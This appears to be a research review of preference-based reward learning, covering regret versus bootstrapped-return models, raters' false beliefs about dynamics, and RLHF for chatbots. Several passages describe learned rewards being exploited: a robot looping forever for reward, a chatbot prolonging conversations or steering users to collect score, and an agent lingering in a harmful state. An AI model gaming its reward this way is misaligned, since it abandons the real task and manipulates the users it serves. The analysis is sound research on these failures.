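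Suppose the robot can also step back from M to S. On safe ice, this step has an advantage of −1 + 8 − 9 = −2, so walking from S to M and back totals −2. Adding the constant to each step makes the total $-2 + 2c$. At $c = 1.1$, each lap earns 0.2 and the robot can repeat it forever, while crossing to the goal earns 2.2 only once, so the robot never finishes the trip. A negative constant causes the opposite problem in tasks where the agent should keep going, such as patrolling a building. Each step then earns a negative reward, so the agent ends the run as soon as it can.

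Knox and colleagues proposed a general rule based on the loop with the highest total reward under the fitted function. If that total is positive, the agent avoids ending the run, and if it is negative, the agent tries to end it. Either behaviour can be right or wrong for the task.

In the preprint of the same paper, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) checked this rule in 90 grid worlds of at most ten squares. They varied the number of answers, the length of the clips and whether the simulated raters made mistakes, which gave 1,080 runs. In 1,005 of them, maximising the total worked exactly as well as picking the highest-scoring action. In the other 75, the rule correctly predicted the better method 73 times, and both methods were close to optimal in the remaining two. The rule came from an analysis of 90 small grid worlds, apparently the same ones, so the test was not fully independent.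 Knox and colleagues had not worked out what makes the best loop's total positive or negative.

The remedy they tested is the one they had already used for partial return, clips that continue after the end of a run with empty steps worth 0. At the pond, a rater might compare these two clips:

- The robot steps from S to M and then to the goal, for a fitted total of $2c$.
- The robot steps from M to the goal and then stays there for one empty step, for a fitted total of $c + 0$.

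Neither clip contains a mistake, so raters who judge by regret split evenly between them. The fitted totals must then be equal, so $c = 0$.

Knox and colleagues tried this in 30 larger grid worlds with three-step clips. Agents that maximised the total did much better when the data included such clips, while agents that picked the highest-scoring action did about equally well either way. The clips brought the highest score in each state closer to 0, but not all the way, so an arbitrary tendency to seek or avoid an ending often remained. Knox and colleagues warn against taking their results as proof that assuming partial return is safe.

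A designer could instead subtract the highest score in each state from all the scores in that state. This eliminated every difference between the two methods in the 90 tiny worlds. Knox and colleagues still advise against it, because picking the highest-scoring action is simpler if raters judge by regret, and the subtraction can destroy information if they judge by partial return. At the pond, it would turn the true reward into 0 for every step on either route, so the robot would have no basis for choosing between them.

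Another solution is to fit the policy directly, as Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) did in *Contrastive Preference Learning*. A policy's probabilities for the actions in a state have to add up to 1, so the fit cannot include an arbitrary constant.

They tested this method on six simulated robot-arm tasks, using answers based on the advantages of an expert policy. For comparison, they fitted a function to the same answers and trained another agent with that function as its reward. With one comparison for every two clips, the direct method did better on five of the six tasks when the agents received numerical descriptions of the scene. When they received images, the two methods performed about equally well on most tasks, but the direct method trained in 10.2 hours instead of 16.5 and used less than a quarter of the parameters.

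The results were less consistent with 100 or 500 human answers per data set. The direct method beat the reward-based one on three of four data sets but scored only 48 against 72 on the fourth. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the answers in that data set did not follow regret, because one person gave them all using a rule decided in advance.

### When the ice gets thinner

Suppose the algorithm learned its function while the ice was safe, and the ice now fails half the time. The table compares the true reward with two functions calculated for safe ice. One is the true reward shaped by $V^*$, and the other is the optimal advantage. Both use the old state values, so neither accounts for the change in the ice.

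| | True reward | Shaped reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| S to M | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| S to L1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| L1 to L2 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| M or L2 to goal | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| M to a fall | −11 | −20 | 0 |
| **Average total for crossing the thin ice** | −2 | −10 | 0 |
| **Total for going round** | 7 | −1 | −1 |

An agent with the true reward can replan its route and go round, for a return of 7. An agent with the shaped reward does the same, because shaping lowers both routes' totals by 8. The agent with the advantage function still scores 0 for crossing and −1 for going round, so it crosses and averages a true return of −2. More practice on the thin ice wouldn't help, because a fall doesn't lower its score. Picking the highest-scoring action leads to the same mistake, as does fitting the policy directly.

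Nobody saw a fall while the ice was safe, so raters who judge by partial return could not have taught the algorithm to avoid one either. But regret causes a problem even if falls do appear in the clips. Suppose the ice originally fails 1% of the time. Crossing is still best, with an average return of 7.8. Shaping by $V^*$ then gives 0.2 to a step from M that reaches the goal and −19.8 to one that ends in a fall. Weighted by probability, these average to 0, which is the score the advantage function gives both outcomes. Raters who judge by partial return would strongly prefer the clip without the fall, and their answers would teach the algorithm to avoid falls when the ice gets thinner. Raters who judge by regret would not teach it this, because they regard the fall as bad luck after a good decision.

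Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, show how general this problem is. The rewards for an action's possible outcomes affect its optimal $Q$ value only through their average, so they can shift between outcomes without changing that value if the average stays the same. When the dynamics change, the average can change too. They prove that for every state and action whose dynamics change, and any chosen average reward, some reward function fits the original data perfectly and gives that average under the new dynamics.

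The proof covers anything that can be calculated from $Q^*$, including regret. Even an algorithm that correctly assumes that raters judge by regret therefore has no guarantee that its reward function will work in a changed environment. Regret is identifiable only for the environment in which the raters judged. The strong form of the result requires that the reward can depend on the outcome of a step, as it does at the pond, so an algorithm that restricts the form of the reward, for instance to fixed amounts for coins and roadblocks, may do better.

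Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, encountered the same failure when learning from demonstrations. They describe the advantage as a valid but heavily "entangled" reward, because it judges every action against the best policy for the original environment. Their remedy is to fit two functions at once, a reward $g(s)$ that depends only on the current state and a potential $h(s)$ that absorbs expectations about the future:

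$$f(s,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s).$$

Only $g$ is used in the new environment. Bootstrapped return makes a similar separation for comparisons.

Fu and colleagues first tested this in random environments with 16 states, where the true reward depended only on the state. After they changed the dynamics, an agent trained on $g(s)$ behaved optimally, while an agent trained on a fitted reward that also depended on the action did little better than chance. They then trained a reward function on a four-legged robot that walked normally, and used it to train a robot with two disabled, shortened legs. With $g(s)$, this robot learned to turn and crawl forward on its hind legs. It scored 130, compared with 316 when trained on the true reward. Copying the original policy scored −59, and none of the alternative methods moved the robot forward. The guarantee for this remedy holds only if the true reward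 also depends on the state alone, which excludes tasks where some actions are undesirable in themselves.

### Does this explain how chatbots are trained?

In a conversation, the state is everything written so far, the action is the assistant's next response, and the dynamics describe how the user replies. Standard training scores one response at a time and ignores later turns, which amounts to setting the discount factor to 0. This is hard to justify if the score is a reward, because a response can affect the rest of the conversation.

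Knox and colleagues point out that the problem disappears if raters judge by regret. The score is then an advantage, which already accounts for later turns, so the best response is the one with the highest score. The training code stays the same. Although language models write a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, Knox and colleagues treat the whole response as a single action, because the user replies only once it is complete.

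The success of chatbots trained this way cannot show which interpretation is right, because the code is the same under both. The answer depends on whether raters take later turns into account. A clarifying question is a good test case, since it gives the user nothing immediately but can lead to a much better answer. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, argue that raters who see only one response struggle to judge the value of such a question, and may prefer a complete answer that guesses what the user meant.

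In one experiment, researchers simulated the user's reply and the model's next answer, then labelled the first response according to whether the user ended up with the right answer. On short factual questions, many of them ambiguous, these labels improved a combined measure of correctness and completeness by 4 to 5% for three small language models, compared with labels that considered only the conversation so far. If the ordinary labels had already accounted for later turns correctly, the gain should have been small. But the users and their preferences were simulated, so the experiment doesn't show how well people anticipate later turns.

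The interpretation also has a mathematical limit because, as in direct preference optimisation, adding the same amount to the scores of all responses to a prompt doesn't change the comparison. Suppose the two responses to each of two prompts have advantages of 0 and −1. The algorithm may fit scores of 5 and 4 for the first prompt and 2 and 1 for the second. The model can still choose the better response to each, but training it to maximise the total score over a whole conversation rewards steering users towards the first prompt. The model may also prolong the conversation to collect more positive scores, like the robot pacing between S and M.

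Kim and colleagues identify the same ambiguity in chains of reasoning. An offset that depends on the state cancels for a single decision but not over several steps, and their regret-based method removes it. A 4-billion-parameter model trained with this method won 60% of comparisons on a set of difficult prompts, against 45% for direct preference optimisation. A method based on a different theory of human choice, in which losses weigh more than gains, won 64%. Language models produced the training responses and judged the results, so this is at best weak evidence that people compare responses by regret.

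If the scores are advantages, they also depend on the kind of conversation raters had in mind. A brief answer may be the best response in a chat, because the user can ask for more detail. A model trained on these scores might then write equally brief answers for a printed leaflet, whose readers cannot ask questions.

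## When the person is wrong about how the environment works

The raters who judged by regret in the examples so far knew how their environment worked, but the two raters at the pond are wrong about theirs. In case 1, the rater thinks that safe ice fails half the time, and in case 2, the rater thinks the ice is safe when it actually fails half the time.

### What each mistake costs

Suppose each rater judges single steps by regret, based on what they believe about the ice, and an algorithm treats the answers as comparisons of reward. The algorithm then fits the optimal advantages for the pond as the rater believes it to be.

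| | Case 1: safe ice, rater distrusts it | Case 2: thin ice, rater trusts it |
|---|---|---|
| Learned reward for S to M | −9 | 0 |
| Learned reward for S to L1 | 0 | −1 |
| Learned reward for later steps | 0 | 0 |
| Route the agent takes | Road | Ice |
| True return of that route | 7 | −2 |
| True return of the best route | 8 | 7 |
| **Loss** | **1** | **9** |

In case 1, the learned reward penalizes stepping onto the ice because the rater expects a fall that never happens. The penalty comes only from the rater's answers, so it would remain even if the robot crossed ten thousand times without getting wet. In case 2, the learned reward scores crossing slightly higher than taking the road, so the robot keeps crossing and falling in.

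The agent's loss depends little on the size of the rater's error. The two routes break even when the probability of failure is 1 in 20. If the true probability $p$ and the rater's estimate are on opposite sides of that threshold, the agent loses $|1 - 20p|$ points. Otherwise it loses nothing. The agent therefore loses exactly as much when the rater thinks safe ice fails 6% of the time as when the rater thinks it always fails. It loses at most 1 point from needless caution, but up to 19 from misplaced trust.

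Research on learning from demonstrations shows a similar pattern. The experiments in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) used simulated demonstrators who underestimated how often their moves would go wrong. The same false belief distorted the inferred reward more in some environments than in others. How much the belief changed the demonstrator's behaviour predicted the distortion better than how false the belief was.

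When a reward function records a person's belief as a reward, that belief also keeps affecting behavior in situations where it no longer applies. *What Do You Want Me To Do?* (Gong, 2022) gives the example of a waterproof delivery robot whose user thinks rain will damage it. The user prefers covered paths on rainy days, so the robot learns that covered paths are rewarding and takes detours through them even in sunshine.

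### Inferring the belief along with the reward

If a false belief distorts the answers, an algorithm could try to infer the belief as well. Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, did this with ratings of single runs instead of comparisons. They assume that the person works out what the robot should do, given the person's own reward function and dynamics belief, and then rates how closely the robot's actions match. If $\tilde\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability with which the person would have chosen each action, the expected rating of a run with $n$ actions is

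$$\text{rating} = \text{top rating} \times \Big(\prod_{i=1}^{n} \tilde\pi(a_i \mid s_i)\Big)^{1/n}.$$

If the person would have chosen the two actions in a run with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4, the run gets 60% of the top rating. The algorithm searches for a reward function and a belief about the environment's dynamics that together make the observed ratings likely.

In a simulated test, a robot moved around a grid of 49 squares with a reward in one corner and a penalty in another. One simulated rater thought the "up" and "down" commands were swapped. This rater wanted the robot at the top, so it approved of "down" commands. An algorithm that assumes the rater understands the commands infers from this approval that the rater likes the bottom of the grid. A second rater had all four directions mixed up. The table shows the distance between the inferred and true rewards, so lower is better.

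| Method | Up and down swapped | All directions mixed up |
|---|---|---|
| Infers reward and belief | 12.2 | 12.6 |
| Earlier joint method, adapted to ratings | 16.4 | 17.6 |
| Same inference, belief assumed correct | 26.7 | 24.0 |
| Standard inverse reinforcement learning, belief assumed correct | 23.3 | 28.0 |

When up and down were swapped, both methods that assumed the person's beliefs were correct converged on the opposite of the true preferences. More ratings would not have helped, because the error was systematic.

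Gong and Zhang then tried the method on people. A robot had to fetch coffee, sometimes in the rain, and could carry an umbrella at the risk of spilling the coffee. Some participants watched a robot on wheels and others watched a humanoid perform the same seven runs. The researchers had made the humanoid less likely to spill, but participants expected it to spill more. Before watching the runs, they rated the risk 3.58 out of 5 for the humanoid and 2.92 for the wheeled robot. They also cared more about the humanoid getting wet (3.67 against 2.83). From the ratings of the runs, the joint method correctly inferred that people cared more about keeping the humanoid dry, whereas the version that assumed participants' beliefs were correct inferred the opposite. Only 12 people in each group gave usable answers, so the study shows that such reversals can happen with real people, but not how common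 they are.

The price of joint inference is ambiguity. In case 1, the rater's answers put the step onto the ice 9 points behind the step onto the road. Three quite different people would give those answers:

- One thinks the ice fails half the time and counts a fall as a loss of 10.
- Another thinks it fails one time in ten but counts a fall as a loss of 90.
- A third trusts the ice completely but dislikes seeing a robot walk on it, enough to take 10 points off that step.

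If the ice actually fails 2% of the time, the robot should cross for the first person and go around for the other two. The robot can't work out which person it is dealing with from comparisons of the opening steps.

Gong and Zhang acknowledge that learning the dynamics belief makes an already ambiguous problem more ambiguous, and they rely on prior assumptions about which rewards and beliefs are likely. They also discuss a 2018 proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that behaviour alone cannot reveal both what people want and how they turn wants into decisions. Gong and Zhang reply that the proof does not apply because they fix the decision rule in advance. That is fair, but the three people above all follow the same decision rule, and the algorithm still can't tell them apart.

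One way to reduce the ambiguity is to first learn what the person believes about how the environment works, using tasks where the goal is known. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, recorded how people act in such tasks, fitted the dynamics under which those actions make sense, and then inferred goals in new tasks. A single known task isn't enough, because a belief that every action leads straight to its goal would explain any behaviour. In a simulated grid world, this method recovered accurate rewards from demonstrations based on mistaken beliefs. Inferring beliefs and rewards together did better than chance but much worse than this method.

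They also had 12 people play Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft with thrusters. People crashed often and played as if gravity were weaker than it was, and the fitted dynamics ran more slowly than the real game. The researchers then used these dynamics to infer where each player was trying to go, and had the computer choose the action that would get there under the real physics. Players landed successfully more often and crashed less. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25. The fitted dynamics may not describe a belief, though, because someone who understands gravity perfectly but reacts slowly would also play as if the game were slower.

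Gong later extended joint inference to comparisons. In this version, apart from a term for the starting state, the score of a clip is

$$f(\sigma) = \sum_t \big[\hat r(s_t, a_t) + \ln \tilde P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\big],$$

where $\tilde P$ is the rater's dynamics belief. A clip scores well if it contains rewarding steps and if the rater finds each of them likely to turn out that way. In one test, a robot could reach its goal through an icy corridor, which it handled well, or a sandy one, in which it could get stuck. The simulated rater believed the opposite. An agent trained with PEBBLE, which assumes that the answers reflect only reward, found the icy route early in training and then abandoned it as the learned reward turned against ice. With 800 answers, the joint method did about as well as training on the true reward, though it needed more practice. On a landing task with a wind the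 rater did not know about, neither method came close to training on the true reward.

The joint method worked better when its search for the rater's belief started from an estimate of the real dynamics instead of a random guess. This makes sense if raters' beliefs are slightly distorted versions of the truth. At the pond, the formula oddly gives both opening steps the same score, because everyone agrees that a robot stepping from S will arrive at M, so $\ln \tilde P = 0$ for both. The rater is worried about the next step, which the clip doesn't show, and the formula has no term for that worry.

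### The Alignment Theorem

Bootstrapped return does have such a term, the rater's estimate of the value of the last state. Marklund and Van Roy open their argument with a robot looking for treasure on a grid. In clip A it takes one step left, and in clip B it takes two steps towards the treasure. The robot loses 1 point per step, so A has the higher partial return, but most people would prefer B. A rater who thinks that the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, would prefer A because it looks like a shortcut. If an algorithm is built on the assumption that the rater knows the grid has solid edges, it can explain that preference only by placing a large reward at the left edge. An algorithm that uses bootstrapped return can instead explain it by the rater's high estimate of the value of being there.

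To show when this works, they start from preferences between lotteries, which are probability distributions over endless futures, and make two assumptions.

**Axiom 1.** There is a reward function for which ranking all lotteries by expected long-run total reward matches the person's ranking.

**Axiom 2.** The person has a fixed idea of how things continue after any clip, consisting of an imagined policy $\tilde\pi$ and a dynamics belief $\tilde P$. The person prefers one clip to another exactly when they prefer the lottery that follows from it:

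$$\sigma^1 \succeq \sigma^2 \iff \text{Lottery}_{\tilde\pi,\tilde P}(\sigma^1) \succeq \text{Lottery}_{\tilde\pi,\tilde P}(\sigma^2).$$

The imagined future can be completely wrong, and the imagined policy can be bad. The only condition is that, in the person's mind, the starting point doesn't affect how much time the agent spends in each state in the long run.

The Alignment Theorem then guarantees that some reward function $r$ and value function $V$ have bootstrapped returns that rank all clips as the person does. In any such pair, $r$ also ranks all lotteries as the person does. An algorithm that finds such a pair therefore recovers what the person wants, even if it never learns whether their beliefs are true.

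The proof of the first part splits an imagined future into the rewards inside the clip and those that come afterwards. The total of the later rewards depends only on the clip's last state, so it is a function $V(s_k)$. The rewards of an endless future could add up to an infinite total, so the proof subtracts the imagined average reward from every step. This average depends on the person's beliefs, but it is the same for every step, so subtracting it does not change which endless future is better.

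The proof of the theorem's second part uses comparisons between clips that end in the same state, so that $V$ cancels. If the worst step is worth 0, the best 1, and some other step 0.4, then a long clip that repeats this other step will beat a mixture of best and worst steps when fewer than 40% of the steps in the mixture are the best one, and lose when more than 40% are. Enough such comparisons determine every reward, apart from the overall scale and an added constant.

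The guarantee is strong because the proof counts every sequence of states and actions as a clip, including sequences in which the robot jumps between distant places. No real rater could judge all of these clips, some of which must be very long. Short clips are enough if people's mistakes follow the logistic curve, an assumption that Knox and colleagues did not want to rely on.

### Learning the two functions

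The algorithm keeps the usual loss but fits two functions, $\hat r$ and $\hat V$, and scores each clip by its bootstrapped return. The agent then trains on $\hat r$ alone.

Marklund and Van Roy tested this on a five-by-five grid with two simulated raters. Both wanted the robot to reach the top right corner and stay there. One knew that the grid had walls, while the other thought it wrapped around and therefore valued all the corners highly. The raters compared clips of three random moves, and their answers followed the logistic formula. They gave different answers, but the algorithm recovered the same reward function from both.

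However, it needed a lot of data. On a task with 25 states and rewards scaled between 0 and 1, the error fell to 0.1 only after about 15,000 answers, which would take 12 to 21 hours at three to five seconds per answer. Learning was even slower when the researchers multiplied the first rater's value estimates by 2, 4 or 8. A likely reason is that large values decide most comparisons by themselves, so the answers contain little information about the rewards inside the clips. Comparing only clips that ended in the same state removed this influence and made learning faster, especially when the values were large.

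The method also works despite some mistaken assumptions about how raters judge. The table shows whether, according to Marklund and Van Roy, an algorithm with unlimited answers from the rater learns a reward that leads to what the rater wants.

| How raters judge | Algorithm assumes partial return | Algorithm assumes regret | Algorithm assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
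| Regret, with correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Regret, with false beliefs | No | No | No |
| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

The third row shows a serious limitation. Under regret, a false belief affects the score of every step, not just the value of the last state. Since the answers in the delivery study fell about midway between regret and bootstrapped return, false beliefs may affect real answers in ways that the method can't remove.

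Removing most of the influence of beliefs may not be enough either. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) construct a case in which a small remaining influence does great damage, even though the rater's beliefs are correct. An agent starts in a neutral state that has a reward of 0 and is hard to leave. After leaving, it passes through a state with a reward of −1, reaches a goal with a reward of 20, and returns to the start. If the chance of leaving the start is 1 in 100 at each step, the best policy earns 19 points every 102 steps on average, or about 0.19 per step.

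Suppose the learned reward is right except that it gives the unpleasant state +1 instead of −1, because raters like where it leads. An agent that stays there collects 1 point of learned reward per step, while completing the cycle brings 21 points every 102 steps, or about 0.21 per step. The agent therefore stays, and its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest possible average. This failure requires a valuable goal that the agent can't visit often and an unpleasant state on the way to it where the agent can stay, and not every environment has both. Marklund and colleagues also prove that if raters judge by bootstrapped return and compare single steps from the same state, the usual fit makes an extreme form of this mistake, in which the learned reward is the value function plus a constant.

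### Separating the step from the danger

Runs at the pond are finite, so the theorem does not cover them exactly, but the same cancellation occurs. When a rater compares a robot that is already at M with one that walks from S to M, both end at M, so whatever the rater thinks of the ice ahead applies to both and cancels out.

| Clip | Bootstrapped return, rater who distrusts the ice | Bootstrapped return, rater who trusts it |
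|---|---|---|
| Already at M | −1 | 9 |
| S to M | −1 − 1 = −2 | −1 + 9 = 8 |
| Already at L1 | 8 | 8 |
| S to L1 | −1 + 8 = 7 | −1 + 8 = 7 |

Both raters put the robot already at M 1 point ahead, so 73% of people like either of them would choose it. The comparison isolates the penalty for the step. The same comparison at L1 gives the same penalty, so the algorithm learns that stepping onto the ice is no worse in itself than stepping onto the road. It records the raters' disagreement in $\hat V(M)$, which is 9 points below $\hat V(L1)$ for one rater and 1 point above it for the other. An agent also given the rewards for the goal and for a fall, and the real state of the ice, then chooses the best route in both cases.

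Learning those other rewards requires similar pairs, such as a robot that falls on the step out of M and one that is already in the water. Large differences are hard to measure from raters' choices. Only about one rater in 8,000 would choose a clip that is 9 points worse than the other, so it would take tens of thousands of answers to distinguish a difference of 9 from one of 8.

These comparisons need clips of different lengths with the same last state, and some of the clips contain no movement. Such pairs are easy to produce on a grid, but two recordings of a real robot almost never end in exactly the same position, so the values would cancel only approximately. The comparison is also an odd one to ask a person to make, because someone who sees a robot standing on the ice next to one that walks there may prefer the second simply because it is doing something.

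A more serious problem arises if raters also consider the starting state. The delivery study fitted weights of 0.94 for the value of the last state and −0.53 for the first. With those weights, the comparison at M would show a step cost of about 5.2 for the rater who distrusts the ice and 0.5 for the one who trusts it, when the true cost is 1, so the learned reward would again include the rater's belief. Comparing clips that share both their first and last states, such as a complete successful crossing and a complete trip by road, would avoid this. A rater might still mark down the crossing as a reckless decision that happened to work out.

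The theorem also assumes that the rater's belief stays the same. After watching the robot cross safely a few times, a sensible person would begin to trust the ice. Marklund and Van Roy suggest modelling the rater as someone who is uncertain about the dynamics and learns from the clips, but they leave this for later work.

The agent's model of the dynamics may be wrong too. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) shows that errors in this model add error to the fitted reward, on top of the usual error from having too few answers. *RENEW* (2026) gives an example in which the rater is right about the world and the agent is wrong. The agent wrongly predicts that it can teleport through the walls of a maze. A rater comparing its imagined runs may prefer the one with teleporting because it reaches the goal sooner, and that preference then reinforces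 the agent's mistake.

### Does one reward suit both the person and the robot?

Marklund and Van Roy's method assumes that the person has a single reward function that remains correct under any dynamics. In *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) argue that there may be no such function. They consider people who write a reward instead of comparing clips. Such a person starts with expectations about which states the robot should visit and how often, then picks a reward that would produce this behaviour in the environment as they imagine it. Mechergui and Sreedharan call a reward human-sufficient if every policy the person thinks the robot might choose under it meets these expectations. They call it misspecified if some policy that is optimal for it in the real environment fails to meet them.

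Their Theorem 1 holds that in some cases every human-sufficient reward is misspecified. The proof uses a robot with two switches, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one. The person mixes up the switches, believing, for example, that the left one leads to the safe state when the right one does.

| Reward | What the person expects | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| +1 for pressing left | Presses left, ends up safe | Presses left, ends up unsafe |
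| +1 for pressing right | Presses right, ends up unsafe | Presses right, ends up safe |
| +1 for being in the safe state | Presses left, ends up safe | Presses right, ends up safe |

The first two rows support the argument. The person would choose the reward for pressing left, which fails, and reject the one for pressing right, which works. But the third reward satisfies the person and works in reality, so the example does not prove the theorem.

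The paper defines rewards for taking an action in a state, so one possible defence is that the robot can't be rewarded in an end state, where it can no longer act. However, the paper measures visits to a state by adding up how often the robot takes each action there. By this measure, the robot can visit the safe state only if it takes some action there, even if it only waits, and that action can be rewarded. The paper's experiments also attach rewards directly to states.

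A different example supports the theorem better, at least for rewards that depend only on the state. Suppose a person wants a robot to inspect two rooms, A and B. The person thinks the robot starts in A and can move to B, where it must then stay. For the robot to leave A, being in B has to earn more per step than being in A. In reality the robot starts in B and can move to A, so being in A has to earn more. No reward based only on the current room can meet both conditions. The conflict arises because the state is described too coarsely. If the state also included which rooms the robot had already visited, a reward for the first visit to each room would work in both the imagined building and the real one. Mechergui and Sreedharan mention this kind of extended state as a way to express expectations about the order of visits.

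The two papers disagree about what a reward function is. Marklund and Van Roy treat it as a description of what matters to the person, so it shouldn't change when the dynamics do. Mechergui and Sreedharan treat it as an instruction that the person chose, partly based on their beliefs, to produce certain behaviour. Both descriptions fit real cases. A reward for getting across the pond dry describes what matters to the person, while a hand-written penalty for stepping onto the ice is an instruction. Axiom 1 rules out instructions by assumption, and Theorem 1 is convincing mainly for people who write rewards as instructions.

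Mechergui and Sreedharan therefore have the robot recover the expectations behind the reward. Their algorithm works out which states the robot would always visit, and which it would never visit, if it followed the reward optimally in the environment the person imagines. It then looks for a policy that, in the real environment, visits every state in the first group and none in the second. If there isn't one, it asks questions such as whether it really needs to avoid a certain state. In tests on grids with up to 144 squares, a program with access to the right answers replied to these questions. The algorithm asked between 1.4 and 14 questions on average and took less than four minutes. A simplified version of inverse reward design, which can't ask questions, broke between about one and six expectations per task on average.

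At the pond, this algorithm would prevent the larger loss in case 2 but not the smaller one in case 1. Suppose each person writes down the true reward. In case 2, the person imagines a safe crossing that never touches the road or the water. The robot can't guarantee that on the real ice, so it has to ask, and it learns that it must stay out of the water but may use the road. It goes round and loses nothing. In case 1, the person imagines the robot going round, and it can do that, so it asks nothing and loses 1 point. Some designers would accept that loss so that the robot behaves as people expect, which is the aim of what Gong calls explicable policy search. The algorithm also needs the person's beliefs about the ice as input.

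## Asking which behaviour is expected instead of which is better

The methods so far ask raters which segment is better, then try to remove the influence of the raters' expectations from the answers. In *Explicable Policy Search* (2022), Gong and Zhang instead ask raters which of two segments is more expected, and a designer provides the reward for the task.

Gong and Zhang call behaviour explicable if it matches what an observer expects. People who work near a robot may stop trusting it if it keeps surprising them, even when its behaviour is efficient. *Explicablility as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior* (2016) had used human feedback to learn how far a robot's plans were from the expected ones. In user studies with a simulated car and a delivery robot, the resulting plans scored higher for explicability than the optimal plans. Gong and Zhang extended the idea to continuous movements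 and uncertain outcomes, and their method does not require advance knowledge of how the observer thinks the environment works.

An agent that only did what people expect would repeat their mistakes, so the designer's reward remains part of the objective. Gong adds that this reward may reflect facts about the agent's abilities that the observer doesn't know.

### From surprise to a score

Let $p(\tau)$ be the probability that the agent produces a run $\tau$, and let $\tilde p(\tau)$ be the probability the rater would give it:

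$$p(\tau) = \rho(s_0)\prod_t P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\,\pi(a_t \mid s_t), \qquad \tilde p(\tau) = \rho(s_0)\prod_t \tilde P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\,\tilde\pi(a_t \mid s_t).$$

Here $\rho$ gives the probability of each starting state, $\tilde P$ is the rater's dynamics belief and $\tilde\pi$ is the policy the rater expects the agent to follow. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far apart the two distributions are. It is the average of $\ln\big(p(\tau)/\tilde p(\tau)\big)$ over the runs the agent actually produces, which is zero when the distributions are equal and positive otherwise. Leaving out discounting, the agent maximises

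$$\mathbb{E}_{p}\Big[\sum_t r(s_t, a_t)\Big] - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, \tilde p),$$

where $r$ is the designer's reward and $\lambda$ sets how much expectations count. The divergence asks for more than likely runs. If a rater expects the robot to take a certain route three times in ten, a robot that takes it every time also increases the divergence.

Substituting the two products cancels $\rho$ and turns the penalty into a sum over steps:

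$$-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, \tilde p) = \mathbb{E}_{p}\Big[\sum_t \ln \tilde P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) + \ln \tilde\pi(a_t \mid s_t) - \ln P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) - \ln \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

Only two of the four terms depend on the rater. Together they form the expectedness score:

$$u_H(s, a, s') = \ln \tilde P(s' \mid s, a) + \ln \tilde\pi(a \mid s).$$

The other two terms average out to entropies, which measure how unpredictable something is. $\mathcal{H}_P$ is the entropy of an action's possible outcomes, and $\mathcal{H}_\pi$ is the entropy of the agent's choice of action. In training, the agent therefore receives

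$$r + \lambda\,(u_H + \mathcal{H}_P + \mathcal{H}_\pi)$$

at each step. Gong and Zhang discount all of these terms in the same way, which makes this an approximation of the original objective.

Many reinforcement learning algorithms include $\mathcal{H}_\pi$ to encourage varied actions. $\mathcal{H}_P$ is more unusual because it draws the agent towards places where outcomes are random. Gong and Zhang argue that this happens because the agent's choices matter less there, so its runs can match the rater's expectations even if its policy doesn't.

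Thin ice at the pond, which fails half the time, shows how $\mathcal{H}_P$ and $u_H$ combine. The step out of M has an outcome entropy of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. If the rater knows the true odds, $u_H$ averages −0.69 and the two cancel. If the rater thinks the ice fails only 1% of the time, $u_H$ averages −2.31 and a penalty of 1.61 remains. This rater expects the robot to cross in 69% of runs. A robot that minimised the divergence and ignored the task reward would cross in only 31%, because its falls would surprise the rater so much. In theory, the objective can therefore steer a robot away from a danger that the rater underestimates.

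To learn $u_H$, Gong and Zhang use the same logistic curve as before:

$$P(\sigma^1 \text{ is more expected than } \sigma^2) = \Lambda\Big(\sum_{\sigma^1} u_H - \sum_{\sigma^2} u_H\Big).$$

Adding up $\ln \tilde P$ and $\ln \tilde\pi$ over a segment gives the logarithm of the segment's probability, given its starting state. A rater who thinks one segment is three times as likely as another with the same start therefore picks it 75% of the time. The fit uses the usual cross-entropy loss and is simpler than inferring the rater's belief and reward jointly, because the algorithm never has to separate $\ln \tilde P$ from $\ln \tilde\pi$.

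### Is the score unique?

Gong and Zhang state that exactly one function $u_H$ reproduces the expected distribution of runs. In their proof, the scores in a run must add up to the logarithm of its probability plus a constant $C$. A run with a single step gives

$$u_H = \ln \tilde P + \ln \tilde\pi + C.$$

A run of $n$ steps then contains $nC$, but the condition allows only one $C$, so $C$ must be zero.

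This proof requires runs of different lengths that share the same constant. If every clip in the data has the same length, the constant remains undetermined, as it does for a learned reward.

Skalse and colleagues show more generally how what comparisons reveal about the scores depends on which clips people compare. Suppose the answers follow the logistic formula exactly and the data are unlimited. Comparisons of all possible segments, including single steps and even empty ones, then determine the score of every possible step. If people compare only complete runs from the start, potential-based shaping can change the scores without changing any answers. At the pond, for example, adding 5 to the score of the step from S to M and subtracting 5 from both outcomes of the next step would leave every complete run's total unchanged. Skalse and colleagues leave open what happens when segments have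 a minimum or maximum length, as they usually do in practice.

Raters would also face a strange question if the clips differed in length. When the states are discrete, as at the pond, each additional step multiplies a clip's probability by at most 1, so the formula predicts that raters would pick a complete trip to the goal over its first step alone in at most half of comparisons. But a real rater may well find the complete trip more natural, because it makes sense as a whole.

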